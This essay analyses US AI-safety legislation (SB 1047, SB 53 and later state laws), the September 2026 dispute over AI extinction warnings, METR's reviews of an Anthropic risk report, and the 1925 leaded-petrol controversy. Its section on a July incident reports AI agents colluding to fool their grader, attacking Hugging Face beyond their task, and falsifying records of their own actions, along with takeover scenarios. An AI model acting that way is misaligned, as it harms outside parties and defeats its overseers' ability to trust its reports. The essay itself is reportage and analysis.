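State senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final text, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), would initially have covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and more than $100 million to train. It would also have covered fine-tuned versions of those models (versions trained further on additional data), but only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and cost more than $10 million. The bill would not have covered a start-up that spent $2 million adapting a large company's model. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the computing thresholds, but the dollar thresholds would have changed only with inflation.

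The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. They also included harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight, if the same act by a person would be a serious crime. Harm did not count if the model merely repeated information that ordinary people could get elsewhere.

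Before training a covered model, developers would have had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol that included tests. Before releasing it, they would have had to assess whether it could cause a critical harm and take reasonable care to prevent one. They could not have released a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of such harm. They would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours, and let employees report dangers without retaliation.

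For violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought penalties of up to 10 per cent of the model's computing cost, and up to 30 per cent for later violations. For a model with a computing cost of $100 million, the maximum would have been $10 million and then $30 million. Developers would not have needed a licence, so they would have made the initial decision to release a model and risked a lawsuit if they judged badly.

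### What opponents predicted

Opponents included companies and politicians from both parties. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked Newsom for a veto, and JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024) reports that Nancy Pelosi, a leading Democrat, criticised the bill for its potential harm to innovation. The opponents' most specific predictions were about start-ups, open-weight models and companies leaving the state.

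Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 AI developers, told Wiener in a letter that AI start-ups routinely spent more than $100 million on training. As evidence it cited start-ups that had raised more than that from investors, but the bill's dollar threshold applied to the computing cost of a single model, not to a company's total funding. The firm also predicted that the number of covered models would at least triple within a year as developers used more computing power. It overlooked that covered models also had to exceed the dollar threshold. As computing becomes cheaper, the same number of operations costs less, so some models above the computing threshold would have fallen below the dollar one.

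Its better argument was that a start-up would have to hire lawyers with money it would otherwise spend on computing, while a large company already employs them. The letter added that frightened executives would list every conceivable danger to protect themselves, which would make their risk statements less informative. Part of that fear came from the threat of prosecution for perjury in the draft at the time. Wiener's amendments later that month removed the threat and added the $10 million minimum for fine-tuning, so two of the firm's complaints do not apply to the bill that Newsom received.

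Andreessen Horowitz warned that developers of open-weight models, whose numerical parameters anyone can download and modify, would have to build in a "kill switch" that hackers could also use. The bill's final text required a shutdown capability only for models under the developer's control, which answers that complaint. A more serious problem was that developers had to take reasonable care that modified copies would not pose an unreasonable risk, and the bill counted removing a model's safeguards as a modification. Unlike a company that sells access to its model, a company that has published the weights cannot cut off a user who does this. Open-weight developers might therefore have withheld a model that a closed competitor could sell.

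OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that the bill would "slow the pace of innovation" and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California, according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. Wiener maintained that the bill would also apply to developers outside the state, while Andreessen Horowitz argued that it would not and that a company could therefore avoid it by moving.

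The venture capital firm's strongest evidence came from Europe, where Apple and Meta had said they would withhold some AI products because of European Union regulation. Rules can keep products from customers. But the law that held Apple back was about competition among large technology companies and was not prompted by fear of AI catastrophe, and withholding a product is different from moving a headquarters.

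These predictions were themselves warnings, and Wiener called Andreessen Horowitz fearmongers for making them. The firm objected that its concerns were "important" and "substantive". Its letter nevertheless follows the pattern that Thierer gives for an appeal to fear, in which someone describes a frightening outcome, claims that an action will cause it, and concludes that the action should not be taken. A sign warning of thin ice fits the same pattern. The strength of an appeal to fear depends on the evidence that the frightening outcome will happen, whether that is an AI-assisted attack on the power grid or an exodus from San Francisco.

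### The supporters' replies and the veto

Supporters replied that the bill required little of developers. An analysis for a California State Assembly committee called its requirements "not onerous", because they applied to few models and resembled procedures that developers already claimed to follow. The blogger thezvi, in *Guide to SB 1047*, told smaller developers that apart from some whistleblower protections the bill "does not apply to you, at all". Wiener complained that OpenAI's letter did not criticise any of the bill's provisions. He also rejected the charge that the risks were science fiction, telling KQED that people were already trying to cause the harms in the bill and that AI could make it easier for them.

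If developers already did these things, the bill would have delayed them little but also added little safety, which weakens both sides' arguments. Its main benefit would have been to stop companies from abandoning their promises when a competitor got ahead, and that would also have been its main drawback for a company in a hurry.

The Assembly passed the bill by 49 votes to 15, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds large models, supported it. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) gave reasons that only partly matched the opponents' predictions. He objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, regardless of whether they were used for risky purposes, so it would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the public might feel safer than it was. He also wrote that regulating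 the wrong target could reduce innovation, but he did not predict that companies would leave.

Newsom also disagreed with "those who say there's no problem here to solve" and wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do. In risk governance terms, he accepted that the hazard was real but rejected the bill's way of managing it. His reasoning could have led to a wider law than Wiener's, since a rule based on dangerous uses might have covered the small companies that SB 1047 exempted.

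### SB 53 and the charge of regulatory capture

After the veto, Newsom enlisted AI experts to help the state, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Wiener then introduced another bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. It mainly requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to follow what they publish.

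| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest duties fall on | Developers of models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100 million in computing costs | Developers of models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations with more than $500 million in annual revenue |
| Before release | Test the model, and withhold it if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Publish a report that includes a summary of the risk assessment |
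| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| Civil penalties | Up to 10 per cent of the model's computing cost, then 30 per cent | Up to $1 million per violation |

According to a second California State Assembly analysis, a 2025 draft would also have required audits starting in 2030, to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. Legislators removed the requirement before the final vote.

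Two other states have since passed similar laws. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it will require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks and to report critical incidents within 72 hours, the same deadline as in SB 1047. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

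In October 2025, shortly after Newsom signed SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, David Sacks accused the company on X of pursuing "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture occurs when an industry or company bends regulation to serve its own interests instead of the public's. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging start-ups.

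Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in a public statement that start-ups were among the company's most important customers, so it would gain nothing by harming them. He pointed out that SB 53 exempts smaller companies from its main requirements, and said that Anthropic would prefer a single national standard to a collection of state laws.

The revenue threshold is a good answer to the complaint about start-ups. If complying with a law cost $2 million a year, that would be 40 per cent of revenue for a company earning $5 million, but only 0.4 per cent for one earning $500 million. A company that wanted to use regulation to hurt small competitors would want them to pay that cost, and SB 53 spares them most of it.

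Anthropic could still gain an advantage over its larger competitors. It had published a safety policy before the law required one, so complying with SB 53 cost it little, while other companies had to catch up. Businesses have long used regulation against their competitors. Thierer recounts how Google pressed governments to act against Microsoft, and Microsoft later did the same to Google. But a company can profit from a good rule, just as the fire-extinguisher firm could profit from a true warning. Sacks would need to show that SB 53 harms the public more than it protects them.

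### What the record since then can test

SB 53 has not stopped the companies it covers from raising money or building new models. Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026, the month after the law took effect, and announced Mythos in April. It restricted access to Mythos, but by its own decision. OpenAI later released GPT-5.5.

Growth in investment is weak evidence that SB 53 has cost nothing, because investors might have spent more without it. Compliance costs also need to be compared with what developers would have done without the law. If a developer already tested its models and published the results, only the additional work counts as a cost of the law. A careful study would separate that work from what the developer already did, and measure how many days, if any, the reports delayed releases.

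Some predictions about SB 1047 can be checked even though it never took effect. Researchers can count the models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, estimate what the computing cost, and see how many of the developers were start-ups. If many were, Andreessen Horowitz was right about the threshold and the bill's supporters were wrong. Departures from California would be weaker evidence, because some technology companies would probably have left whatever the legislature did. Andreessen Horowitz's own examples include Tesla and Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which announced moves to Texas years before the bill existed.

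Neither smooth releases nor paperwork problems under SB 53 can show whether SB 1047's opponents were right, because the newer law leaves out the parts of SB 1047 most likely to cause delay. SB 53 does not forbid releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, or require a shutdown capability or an audit. The prediction about open-weight models depended on SB 1047 making developers responsible for modified copies, and SB 53 has no equivalent duty to prevent those copies from causing harm.

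Illinois may supply part of the missing evidence when its audits begin in 2028, since auditors' fees and the time audits take can both be measured. Comparing Illinois with other states will be harder because the same few developers sell their models nationwide. An audit that delayed a release in Illinois would probably delay it in California too.

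## September 2026: warnings from AI researchers and the reply that they are a hoax

SB 53 requires companies to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, but lets them decide how fast to build AI. In September 2026 the dispute turned to how fast they should build it. Between 8 and 14 September, a researcher resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone, the company's chief executive asked the whole industry to slow down, and President Trump called the danger a hoax. Much of the argument stemmed from an incident in July.

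### The July break-in at Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit flaws in software. An agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out a long task by itself. OpenAI meant to keep these agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, though nobody had asked them to.

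OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate. Two came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) traced the attack to the agents' pursuit of high scores. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents tasks with no solution, and the agents worked together on ways to fool the program that graded them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grading worked, rather than to steal the answers. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised that the attack was outside their assignment and joined in anyway. In roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts that the investigators checked, agents also falsified the records of their own actions,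 though only in small ways.

The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they left much of the reading to AI agents. SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* quotes their admission that these agents had "significantly worse judgement and reliability than human researchers". The investigators took no payment, but they accepted about $400,000 of free computing from OpenAI, which could also redact their report. Their investigation covered only part of what happened. According to Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation*, OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and went on compromising the company's own systems after 13 July.

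Other companies had a problem like OpenAI's. Futrelle (2026) recounts in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* that Anthropic's agents had hacked four other companies and Meta's had hacked one.

Futrelle quotes Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, who wrote afterwards that what happened in July seemed to her more than halfway to a complete AI takeover. There is no agreed way to measure how far an incident is from a takeover, so this is an impression, though an unusually well-informed one. The July agents were far from taking over in at least one obvious respect, because much of their activity stopped when their runs ended. To take over, agents would have to keep running after people had noticed them and were trying to shut them down.

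OpenAI replied that its models' tendency to attack computer systems can fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software that come with the public version of ChatGPT, according to Defense One (2026). That is reassuring for people who use ChatGPT, but less so about the company's own tests, which use a different setup and are where the break-in began.

The July incident is good evidence that large numbers of AI agents can cooperate against their developer's wishes and harm people who have nothing to do with their task. It also counts against the argument that developers would keep such systems contained. But the agents were pursuing a better score, and nothing they did suggests that they aimed to kill anyone or were able to. The incident therefore makes loss of control more plausible, but it makes extinction more plausible only to the extent that loss of control would lead to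 extinction, which is what the critics mostly dispute.

### Two warnings from Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic on Tuesday 8 September after about four months there and more than two years at OpenAI. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers intend), publicly agreed with him but stayed in his job. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10 per cent. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC the next day that this figure was "not unreasonable", as Ball recounts.

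Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that Coxon's warning drew 142 million views on X within about 36 hours. The warning also influenced politicians who had not been natural allies of the AI safety movement. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican and one of Washington's most vocal advocates of beating China at AI, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said guardrails were needed.

Coxon made one claim about what his colleagues believed and another about what AI might do. He was well placed to know what his colleagues believed, and Hubinger confirmed it at some risk of embarrassing his employer. The claim about AI has much less support. Hubinger's figure of 10 per cent is a personal judgement, and so is Hinton's view that it is reasonable. Their agreement is some evidence for it, but people who read the same papers and talk to one another can also make the same mistake.

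On 12 September, Dario Amodei asked the industry to slow down, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026). The first was that AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI, which might outrun people's ability to understand and control it. The second was that the July agents had combined devotion to their group with a willingness to attack outsiders, which he thought could have been catastrophic in more capable agents. He feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over "the entire internet" by hijacking vast numbers of computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

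He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its safety work and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

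Amodei believes an extra year or two would now be worth having, because the newer models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, though he was not asking anyone to stop training models. He thought the six-month pause proposed in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

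Sam Altman of OpenAI supported him that weekend. The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) adds that more than 1,000 AI workers had petitioned the American government for regulation.

Amodei's forecast about the internet has a date, unlike most warnings of this kind. If by September 2027 no AI system comes close to the ability he described, he will have been wrong about the timing. It will be harder to tell whether he was wrong about the damage if people have by then put in the safeguards he asked for.

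### The "hoax" posts

Trump replied in a series of posts on Monday 14 September. He called the danger a hoax, put it in the same class as climate change, and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. ABC News reports that he also took credit for stopping Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things, and his government had temporarily banned one of the company's more advanced models. Taking credit for this seems inconsistent with calling the danger a hoax.

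The same day, Trump phoned Jensen Huang while Huang was being interviewed live at a technology conference in Los Angeles, and Huang put him on speakerphone. Trump told the audience that "the robots will not be taking over" (Basu, 2026, *I am the Hoax Buster*). ABC News reports that the two men agreed there was excessive alarmism about AI. Huang's position was milder, since he has described the risks as overblown, which allows for some risk.

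David Sacks had already attributed the alarm to a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that he says includes former Biden administration officials. Basu reports that in the week of Coxon's resignation, Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the warnings were a coordinated "psyop" (psychological operation) connected with the coming elections and with the competition big companies face from open-source models.

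Gathering 1,000 signatures certainly took some coordination, but an organised campaign can still be right. Sacks's theory would need evidence that the people involved did not believe what they were saying, and the available evidence points the other way. Marcus, who rejects Coxon's forecast but not his sincerity, saw no real evidence behind a thread that portrayed him as a Democratic operative. A hoax is a deliberate deception, so if the people giving the warnings believe them, the warnings are not a hoax, even if the danger is small.

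### Why would an industry ask for rules that hurt it?

In one post, Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". He meant this as a comment on their business sense, but it also counts against the claim that the warnings are self-serving, because people seeking profit do not usually ask for rules that would bankrupt them. Either the rules would not ruin the companies, or the executives have some reason other than money for supporting them.

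The simplest explanation for the warnings is that the people who give them mean what they say. Anyone can write an essay, so what a company gives up is better evidence of sincerity. In October Amodei replied to Nathan Calvin, a critic who had asked what kind of company Anthropic really was, by listing safety measures that had lost the company money or political favour. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the exchange. Amodei's list includes support for SB 53 when AI regulation was unpopular, strict filters against biological misuse, the delay of Mythos, a clash with the Defense Department and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Calvin's list includes computing deals worth $500 billion, heavy spending on automating AI research, and a revised safety policy that dropped an earlier commitment to slow down or stop if Anthropic could not show that the risk was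 under control.

Mowshowitz accepts that the measures on Amodei's list were costly, but thinks other considerations forced the company to take several of them. Both lists are compatible with sincerity. A person who thinks somebody will build dangerous AI anyway might want to build it first and more carefully. Amodei explains the company's existence in roughly this way, but a person who only wanted to build it first could give the same explanation.

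A second possibility is that a slowdown would help whoever is ahead by preserving their lead. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was leading the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. The company had been profitable for two consecutive quarters and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

This explains Amodei's proposal better than it explains Altman's support for it. By Karpf's account OpenAI was losing to Anthropic, and a company that is behind would normally want the chance to catch up. Altman might still gain if a slowdown cut everyone's spending or kept newcomers out, so his support doesn't settle the matter. Karpf's more important objection is that the industry should not police itself, which would hold even if Amodei's motives were entirely good. Amodei partly agrees, since he wants outside evaluators inside the companies and asks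 governments to require them. His second step would need a government's permission, because competition law generally restricts agreements between rivals to limit what they produce.

Rules might also protect companies from lawsuits. A developer that had followed an official standard could tell a court that it had taken reasonable care, and a federal law could replace stricter state ones. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz was unsure it would be better than passing nothing. The threat of lawsuits is real. California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made it foreseeable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (2026).

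But the wish to limit liability is a poor explanation for the warnings themselves. An executive who says publicly that his industry's products might take over the internet helps anyone who later sues, since he can hardly claim that nobody could have foreseen it. The wish to limit liability is more likely to shape the details of a bill, where a few words can decide which state laws survive, so legislators who believe Amodei's warning still have reason to read his drafts closely.

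### Would a slowdown hand the lead to China?

Trump and his allies rely most on the argument that China would overtake the United States in AI if a law or an agreement slowed American developers, who are now ahead, while Chinese developers carried on. An authoritarian government would then have the most powerful AI, with whatever military and economic strength it brings. The world would face the same dangers from AI as before, and Americans would have less say over them.

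Amodei had made much the same argument in January, when he called the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable" in *The Adolescence of Technology*. If companies in democratic countries slowed down, he wrote, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going", and he saw no way of persuading them otherwise. Eight months later he proposed trying to persuade them. He attributes the change to the faster progress since the summer and to the July incident, which both bear on how dangerous AI is but don't make China any easier to persuade.

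His main reply is that a country with a lead can use some of it to work on safety. If American developers are 18 months ahead and take six extra months over safety, they are still a year ahead. If they are six months ahead and take the "extra year or two" that Amodei would like, they end up behind unless China slows down too. The reply therefore works only when the delay is shorter than the lead. A longer delay depends on his third step, the agreement with authoritarian governments, which he acknowledges might be hard to reach and to verify.

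There are some signs that China might be willing to talk. Euronews' *Enter the hoax buster* (2026) reports that China, like Europe, was calling for guardrails on AI in the same week that Trump dismissed them. But a government can call for guardrails without giving anything up, and one that hoped its rival would slow down would make the same call.

Altman answered differently, saying that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". The reasoning is that winning the race is worth little if the winner can't control what it has built. How persuasive this is depends on how likely a loss of control is. Someone who thinks it very unlikely will worry more about China, while someone who puts the chance at 10 per cent will find it strange to hurry. The China argument therefore can't replace an estimate of the danger, although politicians often use it that way.

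It also applies to some safety measures much more than to others. A year's delay might end the United States' lead, but letting a few evaluators into the building would not. Safeguards can still put a company at a competitive disadvantage. Defense One reports that after the break-in, engineers at Hugging Face tried to investigate it with OpenAI's tools, but OpenAI's protections against misuse blocked them, so they turned to a Chinese open-weight model instead.

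### Sceptics who are not deniers

Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy's distinction between denialists and sceptics is useful here. On 14 September Trump denied that there was any danger, while Marcus, Ball and the psychologist Steven Pinker dispute the specific forecast that AI will kill everyone soon.

Marcus accepts that AI is already doing harm, but he says he has never seen a sophisticated explanation of how a superintelligent machine that wanted to take over would kill every human being. He adds that the people who predict extinction seem to know nothing about war. He also blames them for enriching the companies they fear, arguing that investors hand over billions more each time someone predicts doom. The companies did get the money, but they also gained paying customers, and Marcus doesn't try to separate the effect of the warnings on investment from that of the customers.

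Ball criticizes interviewers for deferring to Coxon and Hubinger. The journalists assumed that the people who make the technology must know best, whereas Ball thinks the industry has spent years cultivating a myth of its own genius and has come to believe it. He is right that knowing how to train a model doesn't make anyone an authority on how societies break down. But the people who train models are authorities on what those models can do, and the events of July suggest that the models' abilities surprised even them.

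Pinker was arguing with Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025. In one of its endings, an AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. Alexander has put the chance of human extinction from AI at between one in five and one in three. In the autumn of 2026 he challenged Pinker to a public debate with money at stake. Pinker declined in an open letter on 26 September, saying that competitive debates are a bad way of finding the truth. In November he followed with a long essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker 2026), which separates AI safety from AI doom.

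Pinker's essay pokes fun at the scenario's dates, noting that its writers called 2027 their most likely year and that 2027 was then about six weeks away. But the passage he quotes sets the killing in mid-2030. The year in the title is when the writers expected AI to become extremely powerful, and Pinker mentions that their median dates were later. Their forecast may well be wrong, but it was too early for it to have failed in the way he implies.

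The disagreement goes back to *Enlightenment Now* (2018), in which Pinker argues that frightening people about hypothetical disasters can endanger them. He gives several reasons. False alarms can cause catastrophes. For example, American fear of a nonexistent "missile gap" with the Soviet Union contributed to the nuclear arms race, and fear of weapons that Iraq did not have helped to justify the 2003 invasion. People also have limited attention and capacity for worry, and those who come to think that humanity is doomed may stop trying to solve any problem.

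This is a serious argument because it counts the victims of false alarms, whom people who issue warnings tend to forget. But it applies to some warnings more than others. The missile gap and Iraq were disastrous because governments responded by building weapons and starting a war. Slower AI development could also cause deaths, for example by delaying new medicines, but it would be a very different sort of mistake. Of the fears in the 2026 dispute, the fear of falling behind China most resembles the missile gap, since it also concerns a rival's lead and is also used to argue for racing. Pinker's examples are a reason to ask both camps for evidence.

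The estimates differ widely. Alexander's upper figure is more than six times the 5 per cent median among machine-learning researchers that Hoes and Gilardi cite, and Marcus would presumably put the chance of extinction by 2030 close to zero. Nobody has a method for determining which estimate is right. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, objects to the idea of a fixed probability, as if building AI meant rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice". He argues that the size of the risk depends on how carefully people build and govern the technology. If so, a figure like Alexander's means little until he says what he assumes people will do.

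### How METR checked a company's claim that the risk was low

Risk analysts usually address a narrower question than whether humanity will survive. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is a 186-page assessment of the company's own models as of 15 July. One part covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The report bases its case on separate claims that readers can challenge one at a time. These include claims that the models probably have no strong hidden abilities, that the faults Anthropic knows about are likely to do little harm, and that Anthropic is very unlikely to have missed a severe fault that affects a model's behaviour everywhere. The company also lists ways it could be wrong, for instance if models recognise tests more often than it thinks.

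METR reviewed this part in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. They gave much less credit to the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

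If the risk is low because the models have limited capabilities, it will rise with each stronger model unless the safeguards also improve. METR's judgement was therefore valid for July 2026 but could not safely be applied to later models. In the September dispute, the low estimate is evidence against the view that Anthropic's existing models were about to cause a catastrophe, but it does not prove that the company had the problem under control.

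The review was light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could veto publication, although it removed nothing. METR also acknowledged in the July investigation that its work depends on good relations with AI companies and that this had affected some drafting and redaction decisions.

In November METR reported on a different part of the same document, this time with much more access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic limited what METR could publish from this work. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the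 company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

That may be a good commercial reason, and perhaps a good safety reason too, but everyone else has to take METR's word for it. Cotra (2026) had warned about this in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She called the science of losing control of AI "nascent" and said it has no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine its overseers. She also noted that training may only teach models to do well on the tests. Because the methods are so uncertain, outside researchers need to see the evidence as well as the conclusions.

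### The president's position in October and November

Trump soon moved away from calling the warnings a hoax. On 4 October he announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, as Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that the "bad elements" of AI needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

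We can only guess at his reasons. AI had already become a political liability by mid-September, as ABC News noted, and the elections were in November. He had stopped denying that there was anything to manage and was now arguing about how much management the country could tolerate, though he kept making the argument about China throughout.

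## Leaded petrol: a demand for facts instead of fears

The AI disputes are too recent to show who was right, but the dispute over leaded petrol is old enough to judge. In 1925 scientists warned that the new lead additive in petrol might slowly poison the public. The companies selling it replied that nobody should give up such a useful product out of fear, and they won the argument, though the scientists turned out to be right.

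The additive was tetraethyl lead, a liquid lead compound that stops an engine from "knocking". A petrol engine gets more work out of its fuel if the piston squeezes the mixture of petrol and air harder before the spark lights it, but squeezing ordinary petrol harder makes it burn too fast, which causes a knocking sound and can damage the engine. In December 1921 researchers at General Motors found that adding about one part of tetraethyl lead to 1,300 parts of petrol prevented this. Charles Kettering, who led the research, said that cars were using only about 5 per cent of the energy in their petrol and that engines designed for the new fuel could be at least 50 per cent more efficient. His account is in the US Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925), the record of a meeting about the additive's safety.

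Lead had been poisoning miners, printers and painters for centuries, so the warnings came early. In October 1922, before leaded petrol went on sale, the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the Public Health Service of "a serious menace to the public health" (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985, *A 'Gift of God'?*). He expected lead dust to hang low over busy streets. The official whose division might have investigated thought a study could take a year and preferred to rely on industry data.

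The industry had no experimental data on the question. Thomas Midgley, who had discovered the additive's effect with his colleagues, told the Surgeon General that they had considered it seriously but that "no actual experimental data has been taken". That December he warned a chemist at Cornell University that the chemist's staff might get painter's colic, a symptom of lead poisoning. LibreTexts' *Tetraethyllead* quotes his reassurance that this was "nothing to worry about as several of our boys have it".

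Leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923, and the first people it killed were workers who made the additive. In the last week of October 1924, five workers died at Standard Oil's plant at Bayway, New Jersey. Another 35 of the 49 workers in the unit had tremors, hallucinations and other signs of severe poisoning. A supervisor told the New York Times that "these men probably went insane because they worked too hard". New York City, Philadelphia and other places banned leaded petrol, and reporters learned of earlier deaths at two other plants. By the following spring, counts of the dead ranged from 11 to 15. The makers suspended sales on 5 May 1925, and the Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, called a conference in Washington for 20 May.

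### Frank Howard's case for the additive

Frank Howard spoke for the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, which General Motors and Standard Oil had set up to sell the additive. He said that industrial civilisation depended on oil, and that the President had recently appointed a committee to find ways of conserving it. After ten years of research, he said, the companies had an "apparent gift of God", a cheap additive that might make each gallon go 50 per cent further, or even twice as far. Howard thought it would be an "unheard-of blunder" to abandon it because some animals had died in experiments and others had not. He argued that "it must be not fears but facts" that decided the matter, and that only proof of harm should stop the work.

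He had a better case than the outcome suggests. The fuel savings were realistic, and Americans then expected their oil to run short. The companies had sold about 300 million gallons of leaded petrol, yet nobody at the conference could name a driver or pedestrian it had poisoned. All the known deaths came from making or blending the concentrated liquid. Robert Kehoe, a physician who studied the additive for the company, complained of newspaper "hysteria" and described a filling-station worker whose dentist blamed leaded petrol for his bad gums, which turned out to be an ordinary case of trench mouth.

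Some of the reassuring evidence was weaker than it looked. Emery Hayhurst, of Ohio's health department, reported that inspectors had found no illness at filling stations in Cincinnati. Rosner and Markowitz later established that Hayhurst was also a consultant to the Ethyl Corporation. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, doubted that one ordinary doctor in a thousand would recognise mild poisoning from inhaled lead.

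Howard also demanded facts from only one side. The saving of 50 per cent was a forecast, because it depended on manufacturers redesigning their engines, which they would not do until the fuel was widely available. Yet Howard treated the risk from lead as if it were only a fear. Nobody had measured that risk, but David Edsall, dean of Harvard's School of Public Health, pointed out that doctors had been observing the effects of lead dust on workers for a hundred years. Edsall considered the hazard established and thought the open question was how large it was.

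Henderson tried to measure it. He and a colleague had already measured carbon monoxide in New York's streets, and he used it to estimate how much lead people there would breathe if cars ran on leaded petrol:

1. The exhaust would contain about 1.4 milligrams of lead for every litre of carbon monoxide.
2. Street air contained about one part of carbon monoxide in 10,000.
3. A man breathing 4,000 to 5,000 litres of this air in ten hours would therefore take in roughly half a milligram of lead.

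According to one authority, a daily dose of one milligram of lead would almost certainly cause poisoning. Henderson's figure was rough, and he acknowledged that some of the lead would stick in the exhaust system, but it was a better reason for concern than the deaths of a few animals.

He had been less careful the previous autumn. After the deaths at Bayway, he told newspapers that a faulty car on Fifth Avenue could cause "gas poisoning and mania" among passers-by (Kovarik 2005, *Ethyl*). No such case came up at the conference. By April 1925 he was making a much better prediction. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* quotes him as saying that poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be "in nearly universal use before the public and the government awakens".

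### The replies to Howard and the dispute over sales

Howard had spoken as if the companies had only just discovered the health question. Henderson called this "not quite an ingenuous statement" and produced letters dating back to March 1922, in which the additive's developers had asked him to investigate it. He and other scientists had been willing, provided they could work freely and follow the facts. The company then dropped the matter. Henderson argued that because it had declined to pursue an investigation three years earlier, it should stop sales until someone had carried one out.

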